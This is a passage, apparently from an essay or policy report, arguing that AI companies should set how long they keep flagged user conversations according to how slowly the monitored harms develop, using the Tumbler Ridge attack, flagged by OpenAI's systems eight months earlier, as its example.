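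Investigators would be much less able to trace a particular harm. The Tumbler Ridge attack came eight months after OpenAI's systems flagged the user's account. If a filter had closed that alert and the company had deleted the content after 30 days, investigators would have had only a 1% chance of finding the conversation in the archive. Keeping high-scoring alerts for longer would improve the odds, but the company would then hold the most sensitive conversations for the longest time. A company should therefore base the retention period on how long the harms it monitors usually take to develop. A month may be enough for payment fraud that customers notice on their next statement, but it is too short for threats of violence.
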